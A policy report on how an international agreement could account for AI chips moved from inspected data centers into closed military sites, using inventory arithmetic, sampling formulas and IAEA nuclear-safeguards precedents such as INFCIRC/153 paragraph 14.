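# Accounting for AI chips moved from inspected sites into closed military stocks

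## AI chips, inspections and sites the military keeps closed

States could in principle agree to limit how they develop or use powerful AI systems and check each other's compliance. The more detailed proposals start from hardware. Anyone can copy an AI model and hide it on a disk, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months in large buildings that use a lot of power. Inspectors can visit those buildings and count the processors. However, some of the buildings serve armed forces or intelligence agencies, and a state that opens its commercial data centers may well refuse to open these. An agreement could accept that refusal, record every processor moved from inspected sites to closed ones, and limit what the closed sites may hold. No government or research group seems to have published a scheme for exactly this arrangement, so anyone studying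 it has to draw on proposals for wider inspection and on the long experience of nuclear inspectors.

US-Chinese diplomacy is a long way from any of this. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping that November, Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor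 it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### What an AI chip is

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying very large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once where an ordinary processor does a few. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made for video games). Google designs its own, the TPU (tensor processing unit).

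A treaty would have to define what counts as one chip. Buyers get a package, which is one or more pieces of silicon with stacks of fast memory beside them, fixed to a circuit board. Nvidia's B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so it could count as one item or two. The package is probably the better unit, because taking it apart ruins it.

Training a leading AI model takes many chips. A standard Nvidia H100 server holds eight, and operators stack several servers in a rack, a steel cabinet somewhat taller than a person. In some newer designs, the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, connects 72 chips in a liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a tonne. Fast cables join the racks into a cluster. Chips usually travel inside servers or whole racks, so someone who counts cabinets on a truck can work out the number of chips only if they know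 the cabinet model and nobody has added or removed boards.

### Why proposed agreements count chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, gives general reasons for tracking AI chips. Advanced AI needs computing power. Large clusters are hard to hide, and inspectors can measure the hardware. Because it is physical, states can also withhold it, which they cannot do with an algorithm once it is public. Few companies make the hardware, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, produces roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things a verification system could track. It also warns that supply chains would need better protection against smuggling and tampering before such figures would be of much use between rivals, who grant each other little access or trust.

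The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, has a far more ambitious plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues think this is practical for much the same reasons as the Board does: the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them.

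Such a plan requires inspectors to do more than count chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centers or in large scattered collections of chips. They can't do the first job at a closed military site, because nobody from outside may see what the chips there are doing, so an agreement can limit only how many chips the site holds.

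### The H100-equivalent

A bare count of chips would be a poor limit, since chips differ so much in power. Analysts therefore convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The usual method compares arithmetic speed. Nvidia rates the older A100 at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the H100 at about 989 trillion and the B200 at about 2,250 trillion. An A100 is then worth about 0.315 of an H100, and a B200 about 2.275. Take an invented site with 7,000 chips of these three kinds:

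| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,000 | 0.315 | 1,260 |
| H100 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2.275 | 2,275 |
| All | 7,000 | | 5,535 |

If the operator replaces the 4,000 A100s with B200s, the site still holds 7,000 chips, but its capacity rises to 13,375 H100-equivalents. So a limit on closed military stocks has to be set in H100-equivalents, and the records have to list the model of every chip.

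The number of H100s a chip counts as depends on what is measured. The H200, which TechRadar describes as the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under US export licences, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast. It therefore counts as one H100 by arithmetic speed and about 1.4 by memory speed, which often limits a chip when a finished model is answering users. Both measures are valid, so the parties would have to agree in advance on a conversion table and a way of adding new chips to it.

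The plan by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities (16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025). It would also require approval for training runs above 10²² total operations and prohibit runs above 10²⁴. If chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed in practice, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The hypothetical site above would reach 10²⁴ in less than six days.

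Taken literally, the 16-chip rule does not allow a closed military data center of any useful size. If an agreement allows one, its parties have given up on preventing every forbidden training run there and are instead trying to keep the military's closed computing small relative to what leading developers use. Even under a fixed limit, capability would grow because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of computing can produce.

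### Why a state would close some sites

Inspecting chips can be very intrusive. The plan by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, because present methods of checking their use probably require it. A military that runs intelligence analysis, cyber operations or weapons planning on those chips would be letting a rival's experts stand next to them. Baker and colleagues, who were not writing about military sites in particular, treat the theft of models, data and code as a central danger of any verification scheme.

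The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes hardware that would let two parties confirm a fact about a computation without seeing anything else about it, but doubts that the version in today's chips could resist every attack by a state. Expert estimates of what it would take to build something better range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful in the long run, but still expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. A government negotiating before then would have to choose between exposing its military computing and keeping inspectors out.

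The Board also notes that basic facts about computing hardware, such as its location or capacity, can leak strategic information. This is a problem for any limit on a closed stock. A maximum reveals an upper bound on a state's closed military computing, and a running log of deliveries gives rivals a figure closer to the actual amount. A state that mainly wants to hide what its chips are doing could accept that, but a state that wants to hide how many it has could not accept a limit, however well the chips were accounted for.

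### Which chips are on the closed side

In this report, "inspected stock" means the chips at sites that inspectors may enter and count. "Excluded stock" means the chips at military sites that inspectors may not enter, and the "ceiling" is the agreed maximum size of that stock. A chip's location determines which stock it belongs to, regardless of who owns it.

Ownership would be a bad way to decide which chips count as civilian, because commercial companies run classified facilities. Amazon Web Services, for example, has operated a separate cloud for US intelligence agencies since 2014. An ownership rule would count the chips there as civilian even though inspectors could never see them. Conversely, a defence ministry may own servers in an ordinary commercial building, where inspectors could count them. The parties would need a list of closed sites with exact boundaries, and where open and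 closed buildings stand side by side on one campus, the boundary might have to run between them.

A military can also use chips it does not hold by sending work over a network to an inspected data center. This increases the computing available to the military without adding to the excluded stock, so a ceiling on that stock would limit only the computing done where inspectors cannot go. Governments already take remote access seriously. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting it for certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

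### Three ways in

Chips can enter the excluded stock when an operator removes servers from an inspected data center or warehouse and trucks them to a closed site. This is the easiest route to record, because inspectors can identify the chips before they leave. If the operator reports a movement in either direction, it is a declared transfer.

In a redesignation, the government declares a whole inspected site to be a closed military one, and every chip inside joins the closed stock on the same day without being moved. There is little doubt about what the site held if inspectors have just counted its chips, but after a gap of a year they would be relying on the operator's own records for everything that had happened since. Redesignating one large building could also use up most of a ceiling at once.

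In direct supply, a factory or importer delivers new chips straight to the closed site, so they never appear in any inspector's count. The log of shipments and redesignations can then be accurate in every line and still give a total that is far too low. A state that makes its own chips has the most opportunity to do this. Asked in November about selling American chips to China, Trump said that "China makes chips too", KJZZ reported. An agreement could make direct delivery a violation by requiring every new chip to pass through an inspected site first. To detect violations, outsiders would still need to know how many chips the factories produce. The tracking of new production that Scher and colleagues propose, or a chip registry that lists each chip by identifier and holder, would be one source of that information.

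### Two kinds of inventory

Nuclear inspectors account for material in two ways. When it comes as separate objects, such as the numbered fuel assemblies of a power reactor, they count the objects and check the numbers, which is called item accounting. When it is powder or liquid in a processing plant, operators must weigh it and take samples. Each measurement has a small error, and in a large plant these errors add up, so a modest loss can go unnoticed. Finished AI chips can be counted like fuel assemblies, without measurement error, and a missing chip can be identified by its number unless someone has altered the number or swapped the chip for a dud. Chip factories are a little more like processing plants, because the share of working chips on each silicon wafer varies.

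Nuclear accounts are kept by material balance area, an area for which inspectors can determine how much enters and leaves in each transfer and, when necessary, how much is present. Each area has two inventory figures. The book inventory is the last physical count plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is what a new count finds. Suppose inspectors count 10,000 chips at a commercial data center, and over the next year the operator reports 2,000 arrivals and 500 departures. The book inventory is then 11,500. If a new count finds 11,460, 40 chips are missing, and the inspectors can ask for them by serial number.

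A closed site meets only half of the definition, because outsiders might follow what goes in and out but can never count what is there. Their book inventory has to start from an opening balance, which is the stock the state declares on the day the accounts begin. If that declaration was false, or a delivery went unreported, no later count will correct the error. Can outsiders who never enter the closed sites still know that the stock there is below the ceiling?

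## What the arithmetic of declared transfers can bound

Outsiders who are not allowed to count the chips in a closed stock can estimate the number in two ways. They can add up the chips that the state says it has sent to its closed sites, or they can subtract the AI chips they have found elsewhere from the country's total. The first method lets them check only whether the state's declared transfers stay within the ceiling. To show that the actual stock does too, they need the second method, which requires a very good count of all the AI chips in the country.

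### A balance with one term missing

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, closes its accounts with one equation:

*material unaccounted for = (beginning physical inventory + increases − decreases) − ending physical inventory*

The part in brackets is the book inventory. For separate items such as chips, the answer should be zero, and inspectors investigate anything else.

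For a closed military site, outsiders have only a book inventory. It starts from the state's own declaration of its opening stock, and they have no closing physical count to compare it with.

### Two estimates of the same stock

The first estimate is that book inventory:

*excluded stock = opening balance + declared transfers in − verified returns − verified destruction*

The second is an upper bound:

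*excluded stock ≤ total supply − verified inspected stock − verified exports − verified scrap*

Total supply means every AI chip the state has ever made or imported. Each deduction has to be verified, because a state could otherwise lower either figure by claiming that chips had left. The IAEA lists inflated shipments and discards among the known ways of concealing a diversion. For example, a company might report exporting 5,000 chips that it had actually sent to an intelligence agency.

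Here is an invented example, in H100-equivalents:

| By addition | | By subtraction | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 40,000 | Total supply | 1,000,000 |
| Declared transfers in | +60,000 | Verified inspected stock | −850,000 |
| Verified returns and destruction | 0 | Verified exports and scrap | −20,000 |
| Book stock | 100,000 | Upper bound | 130,000 |

Suppose the ceiling is 110,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, the state is 10,000 below it, but inspectors cannot locate another 30,000 (the unlocated remainder). All of these could be inside the closed sites, so inspectors can rule out only a stock above 130,000. To verify that the state is within the ceiling, they would have to find at least 20,000 of the 30,000 somewhere else.

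Most of the remainder may well have an innocent explanation. It could include chips in university laboratories too small to report them, unsold stock at dealers, and broken boards thrown away without a witness. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, did a rough subtraction of this kind for the whole world and were left with about a million chips of unknown ownership, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. They were looking for secret data centers, but the same reasoning applies to known sites that inspectors can't enter.

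A state could also declare too large an opening balance. This does no harm under a fixed ceiling, because the state uses up its own allowance on chips it doesn't have. But if the ceiling is a percentage of the opening balance, declaring chips that don't exist raises the ceiling.

### A small error in a large total

The subtraction uses a very large number to estimate a much smaller one. If the true supply could be 3 percent higher than the million in the example, the upper bound rises by 30,000 H100-equivalents, from 130,000 to 160,000. That error is 30 percent of the book stock. If the military held 2 percent of the country's chips instead of 10 percent, the same error would be one and a half times its entire stock.

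How accurate does the supply figure have to be? In the best case, inspectors have found every chip outside the closed sites, and the state really has 100,000 inside. The ceiling then leaves 10,000 of slack, and the supply figure can be wrong by no more than that. The slack stays the same as the country acquires more chips, so the tolerable percentage shrinks:

| National supply | Largest tolerable error in supply |
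|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.5% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.2% |

Nuclear accountants have the same problem. When the IAEA closes a plant's material balance, it expects a standard error of about 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. It also treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, whatever the size of the plant. An error of 1 percent is one bomb's worth of plutonium at a plant that handles 800 kilograms between two counts, and ten bombs' worth at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms.

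Careful counting can bring the error in an inspected data center's chip count close to zero, so most of the uncertainty will come from the supply figure. A state that has recorded every chip by serial number since it left the factory would have a much smaller error in that figure than one that has to reconstruct ten years of imports from invoices.

Errors in several entries can also combine. Suppose the supply is uncertain by 3 percent, or 30,000 H100-equivalents, and the inspected stock by 1 percent, or 8,500. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the usual formula (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives a combined uncertainty of about 31,200. A state that is hiding chips would make the errors all run in the same direction, which gives a total of 38,500, and this is the safer figure to plan with. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI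 Treaties* (Baker 2023), an earlier study by the lead author of the RAND paper, makes the related point that each part of a verification system needs a tighter margin than the whole, or the margins add up to too much.

A false supply figure is worse than an uncertain one. Suppose a factory sends 25,000 H100-equivalents straight to closed sites and omits them from its production reports, raising the actual excluded stock to 125,000. Inspectors start from a supply of 975,000, subtract 870,000 as before, and get an upper bound of 105,000. They wrongly conclude that the state is under its ceiling of 110,000. Addition still gives 100,000, so the two estimates are closer than they were when the state reported honestly. The supply figure should therefore come at least partly from someone other than the state under inspection, such as a foreign supplier or inspectors at the factory.

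### Checking serial numbers at random

The largest deduction in the example is the inspected stock of 850,000 chips. Inspectors can check a sample of it by choosing serial numbers at random from the operators' lists and asking to see those chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

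To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip when a share *m* of the list is missing, inspectors need this many checks:

*n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − m)*

This is a simple form of the formula Baker uses for AI chips. The result depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for a hundred thousand. The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which would take 23, 69 and 230 checks if 1 percent of the chips were missing.

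Inspectors still have to choose what missing share of the stock they want to be able to detect. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA calculates how many items a violator would need to take to get enough material for a bomb, then sets its sample size to find at least one of them. In the example, the obvious quantity to detect is the 10,000 H100-equivalents of slack under the ceiling. If the inspected stock consists entirely of H100s, this is about 1.2 percent of the stock, and 254 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip. Detecting the loss of only 1,000 chips with the same probability would take about 2,545 checks.

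Inspection looks manageable even for enormous stocks. Baker assumed a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that required between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. He thought this was comparable to the IAEA's present workload, after allowing for the larger economy that so many chips would imply.

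These figures assume that inspectors recognise a problem when they see one. An operator could replace a missing chip with a dud that carries a copied number. If inspectors recognise such duds only 80 percent of the time, the chance of finding one in 300 checks falls from 95 to 91 percent. An operator could also borrow chips back from a closed site for the day of the inspection. The IAEA counters borrowing between nuclear plants by inspecting them at the same time or at short notice, and both methods would work for data centers. Baker also suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Otherwise the operator could always say that the chips on the inspectors' list had left the day before.

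Sampling is harder when chips differ in computing power. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that the IAEA's usual formula assumes that all the items in a group weigh the same. This is rarely quite true, and for chips it can be far from true. Suppose the inspected stock consists of 395,000 H100s and 200,000 B200s, which together make 850,000 H100-equivalents. A state that wants to divert 10,000 H100-equivalents can take 10,000 H100s, or it can take about 4,400 B200s and leave fewer missing chips for inspectors to find. If inspectors spread 254 checks over all the chips, they would detect the missing B200s with only 85 percent probability. They can do better by sampling each model separately. With 135 checks among the B200s and 117 among the H100s, the probability is about 95 percent whichever model the state takes.

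These checks cannot detect chips that were never on a list. If a factory delivered 25,000 chips directly to a closed site, inspectors could still find all 850,000 chips on the operators' lists and see nothing wrong. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration (what it contains is true) and its completeness (nothing is missing from it), and checks that start from the list test only correctness.

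Inspectors can also start with a chip in a rack and look for its number on the list. Baker's outline of a system for AI chips includes such searches, along with searches of rooms that supposedly hold no chips. Both kinds of search can expose unlisted chips in an inspected building. However, Baker was describing an agreement under which every chip must be at a declared site. Here, a state has the strongest motive to keep unlisted chips at the sites that inspectors cannot search.

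### Chips that break and chips that replace them

Chips fail, and the military will want to replace them. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the 100,000 chips in the closed sites fail each year. The military brings in 5,000 replacements a year, and each counts as a new transfer. If outsiders cannot confirm that the failed chips are gone, the book stock rises to 105,000 after one year and 110,000 after two. Replacing the third year's failures would break the ceiling, even though the state still has no more than 100,000 working chips. After ten years, the book stock would be 150,000.

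The parties could respond by giving each side an automatic write-off of, say, 5 percent a year. The book stock would then stay at 100,000, but a state would benefit if its chips lasted longer than assumed. If only 2 percent fail, the military gets 5,000 new chips in the first year and loses 2,000. The working stock passes the ceiling of 110,000 in the fourth year while the books still show 100,000. Nuclear accounts also have an entry for material lost through radioactive decay or use in a reactor, but physicists can calculate those losses. A chip's failure rate depends on how hot it runs and how heavily its owner uses it, and only the military would know that.

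A better option is for the state to bring its broken chips out of the closed site, so that inspectors can identify them before deducting them from the total. For old chips in general, Baker proposes that inspectors watch their destruction or that owners store them under supervision until they are obsolete. Storage would suit a military that wanted to erase or dismantle the surrounding equipment first, but the chips would still have to leave the closed site. If a state refused to release broken chips, perhaps for fear that their memory might reveal something, it would have to accept that they stayed in the total.

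Failures on the civilian side may matter more because it has far more chips. At the same invented rate, 42,500 of the 850,000 inspected H100-equivalents would fail each year. If operators discard one in ten of these without a witness, the unlocated remainder grows by 4,250 a year, and the upper bound on the military's stock rises with it. Within about two and a half years, careless recycling by companies would add as much uncertainty as the entire slack under the ceiling.

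### What the ceiling should limit

A ceiling could limit the number of chips, their combined computing capacity, or the amount that enters the closed sites each year.

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to check, because inspectors only have to compare serial numbers. But it would let a military replace 100,000 H100s with the same number of B200s and more than double its computing capacity.

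Under a limit on capacity, the same military could complete the exchange only by ending up with fewer chips. But the parties would need a conversion table and would have to confirm the model of every chip that goes in. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, similarly counted each type of missile as carrying a set number of warheads. New START later dropped those rules and had inspectors count the warheads on actual missiles, as Baker recounts. Inspectors who can't enter a closed data center can't switch to direct counting, so they would have to keep relying on the table.

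Capacity is also closer to what proposals for AI agreements would control. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set thresholds, expressed as total operations, operations per second or a number of H100s. One would prohibit computing above 10¹⁹ operations per second, and another above 10²⁰. At the H100's rated 16-bit speed, those limits are about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so the closed stock in the example would be roughly at the higher one. The lowest total above which any of the four prohibits a training run is 10²⁴ operations, and the highest is 10²⁷. Running at 40 percent of its rated speed, the stock would reach the lowest in about seven hours and the highest in a little under 300 days. A ceiling of 110,000 therefore does not stop a military from training a large model.

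Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing that a dangerous capability requires. They weren't discussing military stocks, but a ceiling on those stocks would have to fall for the same reason, and a lower ceiling would be harder to verify. If national supply doubled to 2 million chips while the parties halved the ceiling to 55,000, the ceiling would shrink from 11 percent of supply to less than 3 percent. The state would also have to remove chips from its closed sites and prove that it had done so.

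A yearly limit on inflow can be applied without knowing the opening balance, but it restricts only growth. A state that began with 50,000 more chips than it admitted would keep that advantage for as long as the chips worked. The size of the stock also depends heavily on how long chips last. With an inflow of 5,000 a year, a stock of 100,000 stays level if 5 percent of the chips fail each year, but grows toward 250,000 if only 2 percent fail.

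The best choice is probably to set both a ceiling on total capacity and a yearly limit on inflow. The yearly limit prevents a state from using its whole remaining allowance at once, for instance by redesignating a large commercial data center.

### How much error governments have accepted

No way of counting will remove the error completely, so the parties have to decide how much they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments, not seismological ones, about how much doubt a government could accept, and every additional inspection was also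 an opportunity for spying. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, about the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect and how reliably and how soon they must detect it.

The IAEA has put figures on all three parts of that question for nuclear material. The quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The probability of detection is 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material, according to Baker. The time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

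Critics have long thought that this standard is too loose or that the agency can't meet it. According to *Nuclear Policy 101* (2025), US congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 found that even strict inspectors could easily lose track of up to a tenth of the nuclear fuel that plants produced, but governments relied on the agency anyway. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, later argued that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas at Austin, concluded that inspectors could still not be confident of detecting in time the removal of many bombs' worth of material.

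Baker applies a different standard to the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of a violation about five years after Russia began work on a forbidden missile. Five years after that, US officials reportedly said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of what the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Baker concludes that the United States probably discovered the violation before the missiles gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. On this view, verification can be good enough even if it misses a violation for years, provided the violation stays small compared with the forces on each side.

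An agreement on AI chips would need its own version of these figures. Suppose the parties decide they must detect an excess of 10,000 H100-equivalents over the ceiling. At 40 percent of rated speed, those chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, so closing the accounts once a year would be much too slow. However often the accounts closed, the subtraction in the example could not detect such an excess. It could not rule out an excess of 20,000 even if the supply figure is exact, or of 50,000 if that figure may be 3 percent too low.

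A government could sign on those terms if it were prepared to plan as though its rival had 160,000 H100-equivalents in closed military stocks. It might well be willing to if it had several times that many itself. It would have much less reason to accept the risk if it believed that a large enough lead in AI could become permanent, which Daley considers possible.

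## Nuclear rules for taking material out of inspection

Outsiders can add up declared transfers only if the state has a duty to declare them. An agreement on AI chips would therefore need rules on when a chip may leave the inspected stock, whom the state must tell, and whether the chip still counts afterwards. Nuclear lawyers have written such rules for uranium and plutonium, but those rules apply to chips only by analogy.

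The rules follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids its other members to acquire them. These other members must accept safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection and accounting, on all nuclear material in peaceful activities. Their agreements with the IAEA are modelled on its *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. It allows material to leave safeguards in several ways, which differ in who decides and in what the agency still knows afterwards.

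### Material that is used up or sent abroad

Under paragraph 11, safeguards terminate when the IAEA, not the state, determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it has no relevant nuclear use, or cannot practicably be recovered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018) uses the same three conditions and says the IAEA may terminate safeguards on such material if the US government requests it.

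A chip shredded in front of inspectors would pass this test. Age alone would not qualify a chip, because a few thousand A100s can still train a model. To stop accounting for old chips, the parties would have to agree on a performance level below which a chip no longer matters.

Under paragraph 12, which covers exports, the agency terminates safeguards on the material in the exporting state once the recipient state takes responsibility for it, and records the transfer. For all but small shipments, the exporter must normally notify the agency at least two weeks before preparing the material for shipping. The notice gives the expected quantity and composition, the destination and the dates. Inspectors can then check the shipment and put seals on it, but they may not delay it. If the material will not be under safeguards in the recipient state, the exporter must arrange for that state to confirm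 the transfer within three months of accepting responsibility.

Confirmation of receipt by the importing government would be useful for chips too, because it makes an export harder to fake unless that government is an ally willing to help.

The threshold for advance notice is one "effective kilogram". Nuclear negotiators agreed on this unit long ago to add up materials of very different usefulness, much as the H100-equivalent is used to add up different chips. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment (as a decimal), so a tonne of uranium at 5 percent counts as 2.5 effective kilograms.

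### Other uses and small amounts

If a state wants to use nuclear material for a non-nuclear purpose, such as making alloys or ceramics, paragraph 13 requires it to agree with the agency on the circumstances in which safeguards may end. Under paragraph 35, they end only if both sides agree that nobody could practicably recover the material. If recovery is practicable, paragraph 36 provides for an exemption instead, which is easier to reverse. An operator has to bring exempted material back under safeguards to store or process it with safeguarded material. Paragraph 36 also exempts gram quantities in instrument sensors, and plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238.

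The same distinction would work for a chip built into a medical scanner or factory equipment. If an engineer could take the board out and plug it into a server, the chip should at most be exempted, and it should return to the accounts when someone removes it from the machine.

Paragraph 37 lets a state exempt small amounts without specifying a use. The exempted total in the country may never exceed one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with the uranium adjusted for enrichment. Separate limits of 10 tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium apply, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, can raise all of these limits. One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb.

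An AI agreement could exempt small university laboratories in this way. If the parties want to detect an excess of 10,000 H100-equivalents in the closed stock, as in the earlier example, an exemption limit proportional to the nuclear one would be an eighth of that, or 1,250 H100-equivalents for the whole country. That would cover only 78 clusters of 16 H100s, so a large country would probably want a higher limit and would have to accept a larger unlocated remainder.

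### Military use that is not a weapon

The NPT forbids most states to build nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines. Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, explains that the ban covers only explosives and the duty to accept safeguards covers only peaceful activities, so military reactors fall under neither. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, which addresses this gap, the IAEA stops applying safeguards to material for as long as it is in the military activity. The text calls this "non-application", which is distinct from terminating safeguards.

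A state that wants to use paragraph 14 must first tell the IAEA what the activity is. It must also make clear that the activity will not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not be used to make nuclear explosives while safeguards are off. Rockwood (2017), a lawyer at the agency for almost three decades, points out in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* that the requirement to keep earlier promises rules out material that a state received under an IAEA agreement barring military use, even if the agency has since suspended inspections under that agreement. A chip agreement could apply a similar rule to imports. If a foreign supplier sold chips on condition that they stay in civilian use, the buyer could not move them to a closed site, even if the ceiling left room for them.

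The state and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. While safeguards do not apply, the state must keep the agency informed of the "total quantity and composition" of such material in the country and of any exports. For chips, the equivalent of composition would be the number of each model, which is what outsiders need to calculate a total in H100-equivalents.

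The text doesn't specify how often the state has to report. Rockwood reads "kept informed" as implying some reporting during the withdrawal, either at regular intervals or whenever the amount changes. She suggests that the level of detail should depend partly on whether the agency could keep a balance that it can verify when the material comes back.

The agency's agreement covers only timing, procedure, reporting and similar matters. The agency does not approve the military activity, receive classified information about it or have a say in how the military uses the material. A chip agreement with the same limits would reveal how many chips of each model a state holds in closed military stocks, but nothing about what they compute.

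Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, a term the drafters understood broadly. According to Rockwood, they agreed, without writing it into the text, that transport, storage, enrichment and reprocessing are not intrinsically military. Submarine fuel in a navy warehouse should therefore still be under safeguards, and so should used fuel in storage after its removal from the submarine. If an AI agreement followed the same rule, GPUs in an army depot would remain in the inspected stock until they were delivered to a closed data center, so the military could not legally build up a large reserve of spare chips out of inspectors' sight.

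Rockwood expects trouble over the exact point at which nuclear material leaves safeguards, because the IAEA has no right to the classified information that might settle it. The point should be easier to define for chips, because a gate in a fence is a clearer boundary than a step in the manufacture of reactor fuel.

Nuclear accounting rules already cover material moved out of inspection. The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 lists shipments for a "non-safeguarded (non-peaceful) activity" among the decreases in an inventory, and receipts from one among the increases. But the state has until 30 days after the end of the month to report them, so the IAEA might not learn of a March 1 shipment until April 30. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip agreement would need to require notice before each transfer, as INFCIRC/153 does for exports.

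### Material that goes straight to the military

Rockwood argues that INFCIRC/153 does not let a state avoid these rules by sending newly made material directly to its navy. The equivalent for chips would be a factory delivering straight to a closed site. Under paragraph 34(c), uranium becomes subject to safeguards once it is pure enough for enrichment or fuel fabrication and leaves the plant that produced it, or when a state imports it in that condition. The paragraph makes no exception for material with a military purpose. The negotiating records support her reading. Delegates wanted paragraph 14 to apply "whether or not the material was initially under safeguards", and they changed the draft to remove any suggestion that a state could assign material to military use at the moment of production and so keep it out of the accounts.

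Rockwood presents this as an argument, not as settled law. An AI agreement could settle it by requiring every chip to enter the accounts when it leaves the factory or arrives in the country, before it can go to a closed site. The records from before paragraph 14 was adopted also suggest how to treat the opening balance. If the duty to report extends to material that was never under safeguards, a state can't leave out its older military stock on the grounds that no inspector had seen it.

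### Who has to agree

The first draft of paragraph 14 would have required the Board of Governors to approve each arrangement. Mayhew recounts that the negotiators removed this requirement because they wanted arrangements to be quick. Some also argued that no country should be able to block an arrangement because it disliked a use that the NPT permits. He concludes that the IAEA's Director General may consult the Board but doesn't have to.

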